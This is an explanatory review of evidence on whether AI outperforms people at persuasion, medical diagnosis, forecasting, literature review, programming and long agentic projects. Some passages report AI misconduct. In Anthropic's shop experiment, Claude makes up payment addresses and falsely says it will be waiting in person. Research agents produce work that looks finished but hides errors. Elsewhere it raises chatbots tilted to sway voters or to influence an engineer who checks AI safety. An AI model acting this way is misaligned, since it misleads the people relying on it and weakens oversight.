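### Lasting opinions, money and trust

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead was only 1.5 points, and the human figure combines experts with ordinary online workers. Much of the loss probably happens in the first month, since only 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 experiments remained after that time.

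To test whether AI could also get people to act, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, participants who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, while those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. Claude clearly outperformed professionals at their own job, although in a medium unfamiliar to them and for very small sums that participants had only just received. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

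How well an AI changes people's opinions may be a poor guide to how well it gets them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most.

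We can't learn much about trust from these results, because the persuaders in the contests with experts were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or a family doctor can rely on years of goodwill. AI might build up similar goodwill, since many people now talk to the same chatbot every week. Testing that would mean following people for months and comparing the chatbot with a human they had known for as long. We don't even know whether repeated conversations add to the effect of a single one.

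### What if people can ignore the message or hear a rival?

Unlike the participants in these experiments, voters haven't agreed to pay attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports figures from Vector Political, a firm that uses AI to text voters for Democratic candidates. By October 2026, the firm had sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 85 messages. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a partner at the firm put the response rate at 5–10%, perhaps because he was counting people instead of messages. He said that 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, which even at his higher response rate is only 0.5–2% of the people contacted.

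Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside the laboratory. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, with Republicans accounting for about 90%. If the advertisements had worked, he would expect Republicans to have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a sizable real audience.

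This evidence is weaker than it looks. Advertisements aren't interactive, and in the 2025 experiments a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and some of the campaigns that used chatbots were Democratic. OpenAI's first report describes operations that predate the current models. But Tadepalli's explanation for the missing effect is convincing. People who sign up for a study have already given the AI their attention, and may not hold strong views on the subject.

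Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks getting attention is the hard part. Telling people they are talking to an AI may not protect them much once they are listening. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), researchers warned participants in the United States, Canada and Poland beforehand, but the chatbots moved supporters of an opposing candidate by almost 4 points in the United States and up to 10 in the other two countries.

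There seems to be no experiment in which the same person hears an AI and then an expert arguing the other side. Salvi and colleagues' debates come closest, because participants had to argue against their opponent. In most of these debates, people moved further towards the side they had been told to defend. The exception was when they debated GPT-4 and it had personal details about them, but even then its advantage over human opponents wasn't statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest. A voter who hears good arguments from both campaigns may well move less than one who hears from only one campaign.

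### Does a slight advantage matter more at large scale?

AI may not need to be much better than people at persuasion to have large effects. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued that persuasion tools could be dangerous without AGI. A chatbot that only matched a good canvasser could still hold thousands of conversations at once, which no canvasser can do. For a texting campaign, the number of votes changed is roughly

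messages sent × conversations per message × share who switch × share who stay switched

Vector Political's figures supply the first two terms. For the others, Vanguard reports that about one American participant in 25 switched their voting intention, and that a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month. If the same fraction of the switches last, the result is

3,000,000 × 0.012 × 0.04 × ⅓ ≈ 480 votes

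This is probably too high, because someone who answers a text may send only one or two replies. BuzzFeed News' *All Those Texts You Receive From Political Campaigns Actually Work* notes that hundreds of votes sometimes decide a state legislative race, but 3 million messages would be spread over many races. It also says about 100,000 votes in a few states decided the 2016 presidential election. Each voter who switches sides closes the gap by two votes, so a campaign would need 50,000 lasting switches. At these rates, that would take about 3.75 million conversations and more than 300 million messages. About 14 million people voted in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the three closest of those states, so the campaign would have to hold a conversation with more than a quarter of them.

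The formula supports the idea that reach matters more than skill. Doubling either the share of people who switch or the number who reply would double the result, but the number who reply has much more room to grow. But AI makes conversations cheap without making people want to have them. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of the conversation itself.

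The argument is much stronger for chatbots that people already choose to use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one each week, sometimes about politics, so a company that tilted its chatbot's answers wouldn't have to compete for attention. If it changed the vote of one in a thousand of its 100 million users, it would change 100,000 votes. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain this kind of power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Users and journalists might notice a tilt large enough to matter, but a slight one would be harder to detect.

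Scale matters less when one listener has unusual power, such as an official deciding whether to approve a system or an engineer checking whether an AI is safe. Changing that person's mind could matter more than changing thousands of votes. The experiments are a poor guide to such cases. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, and an engineer would also have time to check its claims and consult colleagues. But the engineer might work with the same AI every day for months, and nobody has measured how much influence that would give it.

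## Do claims of superhuman performance in medicine, forecasting and other fields hold up?

Claims of superhuman AI in other fields often rest on weaker comparisons than the one in debating, where the people who lost to AI had time to prepare and could win a cash prize. This problem predates today's chatbots. By 2023, specialised language programs had outscored people on several standard reading tests, and some researchers considered those tests solved.

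### How reading tests flattered machines

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how the human scores on these tests were obtained. The best programs outscored people on six of the ten language tasks in SuperGLUE. But on almost every task, the programs answered all the questions while people answered only a sample, in one case as small as 3%.

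The people AI was compared with often had little reason to try hard. On a SuperGLUE task where programs clearly outscored them, workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, people got about 18% of true-or-false judgements wrong, and nobody reported their pay.

Some of the official answers were also wrong. One question asks what affects an object's change in motion, and the answer key accepts "mass of the object" but rejects "the object's mass". No sensible person would distinguish between the two, but a program trained on similar questions can learn the quirks of whoever wrote the key. Some programs could guess whether a second sentence followed from a first without seeing the first, because words like "not" in the second tended to indicate the answer. Another program's score fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor its answer had appeared in its training data.

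Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but also none that people were still better. Their criticisms suggest five checks for any claim of this kind:

- Were the people among the best at the task, and did they have a reason to try?
- Did the people and the AI get the same questions, time and tools?
- Are the official answers right, and does the scoring reward good work?
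- Could the AI have seen the answers beforehand?
- Is the task in the test as broad as the ability in the claim?

### Diagnosis from written records

The best-known medical claim comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024). *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* reports superhuman performance in all six of its experiments with OpenAI's o1 models.

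The strongest experiment used the records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two senior doctors and o1 each listed possible diagnoses at three stages, with more information each time. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess. The table shows how often each list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it, using the final figures for 76 patients.

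| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is a good result for o1, but two doctors can't represent the best diagnosticians in the world. By the time of hospital admission, o1's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients.

Some of the other experiments also failed to support the claim. On six cases that had never been public, and so could not have been memorised, the model's lead over doctors was small enough to be due to chance. The model also had no statistically significant lead over doctors in listing the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

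*Science* published the work in 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues), with "superhuman" removed from the title and abstract. The new version still reports that the model outperformed doctors in all experiments, but it now lists as a limitation that the model did not always clearly improve on earlier models, and gives those same two results as examples.

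The most quoted figure comes from five cases about what to do next for a patient, where the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using their normal resources. In a letter to *Science*, reproduced in allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critic points out that the marking scheme mostly adds a point for each sensible item and takes none away for unnecessary ones, so a model that lists everything will do well. In another experiment, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful". Brodeur himself told Fortune (2026) that the AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which could do more harm than good.

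allenlimd also objects that five of the six experiments compared the model with doctors' scores from older studies. That matters less than it might seem, because in the experiment behind the 89% figure the doctors had answered the same five cases. But different people graded them, and stricter grading in the earlier study could account for some of the gap.

Other experts praised the methods but doubted how widely the results apply. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that o1 was offering second opinions, not making decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that nobody had analysed which patients it got wrong. Without that analysis, a good average could hide a consistent weakness, as KataGo's did.

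Adam Rodman, one of the paper's senior authors, largely agrees about the limits. He told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that models are good at using information a doctor has already gathered, but not at examining a patient, calling other people or investigating. The paper still supports the narrower claim that a model from 2024 was at least as good as two experienced doctors at suggesting diagnoses from written notes.

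Even that skill may be uneven. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases and found that listing possible diagnoses was consistently their weakest skill. A model could still be better than a doctor at listing diagnoses, so the two papers don't necessarily conflict.

### Microsoft's panel of imaginary doctors

Real doctors have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, measures this skill using 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A language model with the full case file provides more information only when the doctor or AI asks a question or orders a test. Another model judges the final diagnosis, and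 the cost of the tests is added up.

Microsoft's own entrant, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for errors. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model pursued a reaction to antibiotics, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

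| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best individual doctor got 41%. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the gap, since MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. Lenient judging probably doesn't explain it either. Human doctors checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, and when they disagreed with a verdict, they usually thought it was too strict.

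The comparison with people is the weak point. The doctors were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they averaged 12 minutes per case. They couldn't use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. Nori and colleagues set this rule because the cases are online and a quick search might have revealed the answers, and because they wanted to measure what doctors could do unaided. But doctors who see a puzzling patient normally look things up, ask colleagues or refer the patient to a specialist. An offline medical library would have prevented cheating without making the doctors work from memory.

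Nori and colleagues admit most of this. They call their human result a first approximation and ask whether the system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. A team seems the fairer comparison for the most accurate version of MAI-DxO, which combines several panels. They also note that none of the patients in the test were healthy, so the test can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

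MAI-DxO is very probably better at cases this hard than any generalist working alone from memory, but nobody has shown that it is better than a good doctor with normal resources, let alone a hospital.

### What happens with real patients?

Trials with patients have begun, but they don't test whether AI is better than clinicians. In Kenya, 16 clinics enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an AI assistant. That design can show whether AI helps clinicians. In Boston, Google's AMIE system took patients' medical histories and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss. The study tested whether this was safe and practical, so it had no comparison group.

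*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) suggests that a chatbot that does well with a complete description of a medical case may do much worse with the description a patient gives. In the experiment, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten invented medical scenarios, some with a chatbot and some with whatever sources they liked. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using them did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people without one. The chatbots were older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may be better at drawing out the details that people forget to mention.

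### Forecasting the past

In September 2024, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety claimed that a program built on GPT-4o could predict the future at a superhuman level. They tested it on 177 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and compared its forecasts with the site's crowd forecast, which combines many people's predictions and beats most individuals. The program was right 87.7% of the time and the crowd was right 87.0% of the time, a difference of about one question.

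Accuracy is a crude way to score forecasts. If one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 95%, both count as right when it happens. Forecasters therefore often use the Brier score, which for a single question is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Here the cautious forecaster scores 0.16 and the confident one 0.0025, while accuracy treats them as equals.

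A more serious problem was that the events had already happened. The program was supposed to see only information from before them, but that restriction is hard to enforce. For instance, a news site may update an old article without changing its date. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose somebody asked in 2023 whether a company would go bankrupt by 2030. If a researcher can already score that question in 2024, the answer must be yes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe many such leaks in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* and warn that good results on past questions may not carry over to real forecasting.

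FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters, rejected the Center's claim and several similar ones in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, while declaring a conflict of interest. Live tournaments have since provided better evidence. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the bots by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. Many of those bots used newer models than GPT-4o and still lost, so the 2024 program almost certainly couldn't beat the best human forecasters either.

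### Have AI forecasters caught up?

The gap is now much smaller. In the summer of 2025, a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, which cover 173 bots and 297 questions from early 2026, show that the professionals won again, but narrowly.

Metaculus ranks forecasters by how much more probability they gave to what happened than the other entrants did. A score of 20 means about 22% more. The top ten bots scored between 13.2 and 18.9, but each score's uncertainty range was about 8.5 points wide, so their order means little. Seven of the ten came from hobbyists.

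Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that by July 2026 the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's main leaderboard, compared with 36 for top professionals, and expects them to match the professionals about six months later. The estimate assumes specialised forecasting software adds the equivalent of nine months of progress in the underlying models. Several people in the field told the blog that nine months was too low, and a few top human forecasters were no longer confident they could beat the bots.

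Results are more favourable on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions are about statistics such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI drew level on the statistical questions in May. A system from the company Cassi has since ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. The median of many good forecasts is usually harder to beat than the forecast of a typical member of the group.

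But the human forecasts are two years old, and today's models face completely different questions. Warren Hatch makes this objection in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. He has an interest in the answer because he runs Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, but he is right about the comparison. ForecastBench adjusts for how hard each question was, but any error in that adjustment could easily be larger than a narrow lead. Market questions also come with a public price, so a system could do well by starting from that price and changing it slightly.

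The best AI forecasters are therefore about as good as experts, and may be better than most of them. To show that they are superhuman, researchers would need to give the best human forecasters and the best AI systems the same few hundred questions on the same day.

### Reviewing scientific papers

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes PaperQA2, a FutureHouse system that searches for papers, picks out relevant passages and writes an answer with citations. In one test, it answered multiple-choice questions about hard-to-find details in biology papers. The human comparison was better than most because the participants had advanced training in biology, internet access and plenty of time.

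PaperQA2 was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered, compared with 73.8% for the people. But it left far more questions unanswered. Across all questions, it got 66.0% right and the people got 67.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Whether PaperQA2 did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A scientist planning an expensive experiment may prefer a system that gives no answer when it is uncertain, while one who can easily check the answers may not.

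FutureHouse's other two comparisons are weaker. In one, PaperQA2 wrote articles about human genes with fewer unsupported statements than Wikipedia's, but Wikipedia's volunteers aren't the best people at reviewing research. In the other, PaperQA2 looked for contradictions between papers, and experts agreed with about 70% of those it found. The experts were instructed to rely only on extracts and not to consult the papers, so they could confirm that two passages conflicted but not that the papers did.

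A later system, OpenScholar, wrote longer answers to research questions. Scientists preferred answers from its best version to answers written by other experts 70% of the time, largely because the system's answers covered more. Similarly, in the medical result, a long list earned more points than a short one. Reviewers also have to decide which findings to trust, and neither result is good evidence that AI makes that judgment better than a leading specialist.

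### Programming contests and faulty tests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) allows a much cleaner comparison. Teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to solve a set of new programming problems. Hidden tests check each program automatically. At the world finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the students' time limit, while the best of the 139 student teams solved 11. Google's system solved 10, which would have put it second.

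This result passes most of the checks. The human contestants were highly motivated, they had the same problems and time as the AI, and nobody could have seen the answers beforehand. The AI also beat organised groups, not only individuals. But it could run many attempts at once with an undisclosed amount of computing power, and it won only narrowly, by 12 to 11. The contest's eligibility rules also exclude many of the world's best programmers because they are no longer students.

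Tests of everyday programming are less reliable. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs in open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its models often failed and reported that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that could reject a correct fix. Those make up 16% of the whole set, so an excellent programmer might struggle to score much above 84%.

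OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Flawed tests lower models' scores, while familiar problems raise them. A model that scores above 84% may be remembering the original fix, including details that the flawed tests require but the problem description omits. Nobody has given the whole set to expert programmers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model was superhuman. Both the contest and SWE-bench use fairly small, well-defined tasks, unlike software projects that take many hours or days.

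### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues: o1 models at medical reasoning | Expert-level | Strong on written cases, but only two doctors took part in the best experiment |
| Nori and colleagues: MAI-DxO at difficult diagnoses | Unproven | The doctors were generalists working without their usual resources |
| Center for AI Safety: forecasting in 2024 | Refuted | Bots with newer models later lost to professionals on live questions |
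| The best AI forecasters of 2026 | Expert-level | They are close to the top professionals, but the most favourable comparison used different questions |
| FutureHouse: PaperQA2 at literature review | Expert-level | Its answers were more reliable, but it got no more questions right overall |
| OpenAI's system at the 2025 ICPC | Superhuman under test conditions | It beat every team, though all the contestants were students |
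| High scores on SWE-bench Verified | Unproven as superhuman | The set has faulty tests, leaked problems and no expert human score |

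## How far do AI agents fall short of people on long projects?

Long-horizon agency is the ability to run something like a shop or a research project for months without help. It requires deciding what to do next, remembering what has already happened and recovering when things go wrong. Contestants in a programming competition, by contrast, are told which problems to solve. Many people consider long-horizon agency AI's main weakness, but AI agents improved so quickly in 2026 that this belief needs checking again.

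### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays people with the relevant skills to do each task and records how long the successful ones take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. They nearly always succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often at longer ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. One way to write it is

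P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *P* is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives four successes in five attempts.

These lengths refer to human working time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two working days, though the agent may need much less time.

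| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR (2026), a January revision of the tests. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR added Mythos Preview in May.

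The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 4 hours for Mythos Preview. If the model's 50% horizon is 16 hours, then *k* equals 1 and the curve gives it a 29% chance of completing a 40-hour task. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take a person less than ten minutes. An employer who needs reliable work would therefore find the model far less capable than its 50% horizon suggests.

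METR called time-horizon readings above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contained too few tasks that long. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the results don't show the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set of tests with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

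The exact time horizons are still uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. METR had only a few successful human attempts at some tasks, and it estimated the times for tasks nobody completed. If the times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be 7 hours or 37. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more trustworthy than any single horizon. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

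### How small errors add up

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together. Simple arithmetic shows why this is hard. Suppose that a project has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the project. Its chance of finishing is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

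If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and any error makes the project fail, it will finish a 200-step project about 13% of the time. To finish 100 steps 80% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

People also get more than one step in a hundred wrong at many jobs, but they finish long projects because they notice and fix most of their mistakes. If the agent fixed half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing would rise from 37% to 61%. If it fixed nine in ten, the chance would be 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes most of the growth in horizons to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

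This model overstates the harm of some mistakes and understates the harm of others. Many mistakes are harmless, but a bad decision at the start, such as choosing the wrong customers for a product, can make every later step useless even if the agent carries it out perfectly. Checking each step individually would not reveal that kind of error.

### Freelance projects and office software

METR's time horizons come from software and research tasks, most of which a computer can score. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, including animations, architectural plans and video games. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11.5 hours. Agents received the client's instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the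 freelancer's.

The best agent passed on only 2.5% of the projects. That score dates from October 2025, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. It also combines failures of visual judgment with failures of long-horizon agency. An agent that can't tell whether an animation looks right will fail however well it plans.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent comparison, using office work on a computer. Agents operate desktop programs and websites through long workflows, often moving information between several applications. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), there are 108 tasks, and the median human time is about 1.6 hours. For some tasks, the agent needs information or permission from the user, played by a language model.

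There are two ways to score it. *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out both. If *s*ᵢ is the score on task *i*, from 0 to 1, and there are *N* tasks, then

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that filled in nine of ten fields correctly on every form might get a partial score of 90 and a full completion score of zero. The full completion score is more informative for a tax return.

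In August 2026, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported that Qwen-CUA-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a partial score of 53.3% but fully completed only 21.2% of the tasks, taking an average of about 207 steps per task. Under the simple model above, finishing 21% of 207-step tasks would require an agent to get each step right more than 99% of the time. So an agent can be very reliable at each step and still leave four tasks in five unfinished or wrong. Other companies' models may do better, but the gap between the two scores shows that an agent can do a lot of useful-looking work without finishing the job.

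### A shop run by Claude

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people moved the goods. The experiment, called Project Vend, lost money.

Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes several of the failures. Claude sometimes made up the address where customers should send payments. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it started selling metal objects without looking up what they cost, so it sold them at a loss. It once told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

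None of this required expert knowledge of retail, since even a teenager with a weekend job would know which bank account the shop used. When an employee questioned the staff discounts, Claude agreed that they made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff. It announced that it would stop offering them but was offering them again within days.

In December 2025 Anthropic reported that in the second phase, newer models with better tools had mostly stopped making weekly losses. Requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than giving it an AI "chief executive". Employees could still talk the agents into bad deals. Both phases used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so current agents may avoid many of these mistakes. Project Vend is still unusual in testing whether an agent can manage something for weeks while people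 try to take advantage of it.

### Research without an answer key

Research is a harder test of judgement, and AI companies care about it most because they hope to automate their own research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two good papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each paper. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

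The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but they made little progress on the questions themselves, and the authors rejected both papers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a similar result on one of the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on one approach may judge another harshly. But automatic scoring would probably have missed the problem, since the code worked.

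METR found much the same weakness in newer models when it tested them in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks without a clear answer. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

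OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' use of agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. A November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
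|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. This may be worse for a manager than an obvious failure, because someone has to check everything.

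In November, Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's real work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

Mollick (2026), who helped to coin "jagged frontier", is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he says the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This standard is higher than the level of a typical person, but it leaves out dealing with people and the physical world.

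In one trial, he asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, and it succeeded on its first attempt. The keyboard seemed to have no public instructions, so the model read the code of the two apps that control it, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games.

Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before local governments asked for bids. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan at the end of a semester. But he stopped the trial at a demonstration,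 partly because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them anything good. The plan assumed that Fable could easily set up the systems needed to keep the business running, but they didn't exist yet. The trial therefore tested whether Fable could plan a business, which takes days, but not whether it could run one for a year.

In the third trial, Mollick asked Fable to create a fun version of a notoriously demanding literature course, with 6,000 pages of reading, that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable gathered scattered records of the course, wrote about each of the 35 major works and built a website. Other copies of the model criticised every word and checked claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors and thinks the project would have taken people months.

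But the first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which Mollick called "a brutal slog". The next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also confidently explained the poems' rhythm and wording without considering what Auden himself had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told but hadn't noticed any of them itself. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions. A human designer might also have misunderstood him, but a good one would probably have realised that a site full of tests wasn't fun.

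### What do the agents lack?

Agents lack the lasting memory that people have. A model's network normally stays fixed while people use it, so what an agent learns on Monday is available on Friday only if it is still in the text the model is working from or in notes it can look up. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. Notes help a lot, as they did in the Bun port, but the agent has to guess what will matter later and know when to look for it. A bookkeeper who has worked for a company for a year remembers which client always pays late without searching a file.

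Learning on the job takes more than memory. When Claude ran a shop, it could state the lesson about discounts but didn't act on it for long. People turn repeated experience into habits and skills, while an agent that rereads its notes each morning is in some ways still a new employee. An agent with good notes may look as capable as an experienced colleague over six days but much less capable over six months, and none of the tests described here lasts long enough to measure this properly.

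Agents have become much better at noticing errors that they can check, such as a program that crashes or a quotation that doesn't match its source. A second copy of the model can look for these errors too. But in the Auden project, the copies that criticised every word still approved a course that nobody would enjoy. Copies of one model may miss the same problems, so adding more copies won't necessarily help.

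A related weakness is poor judgement when nothing provides a clear score. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with looser restrictions, by having teams use it on difficult scientific problems. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the company's assessment that the model shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work. A researcher with that weakness could work quickly and accurately for months on something that wasn't worth doing.

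### Is the gap closing?

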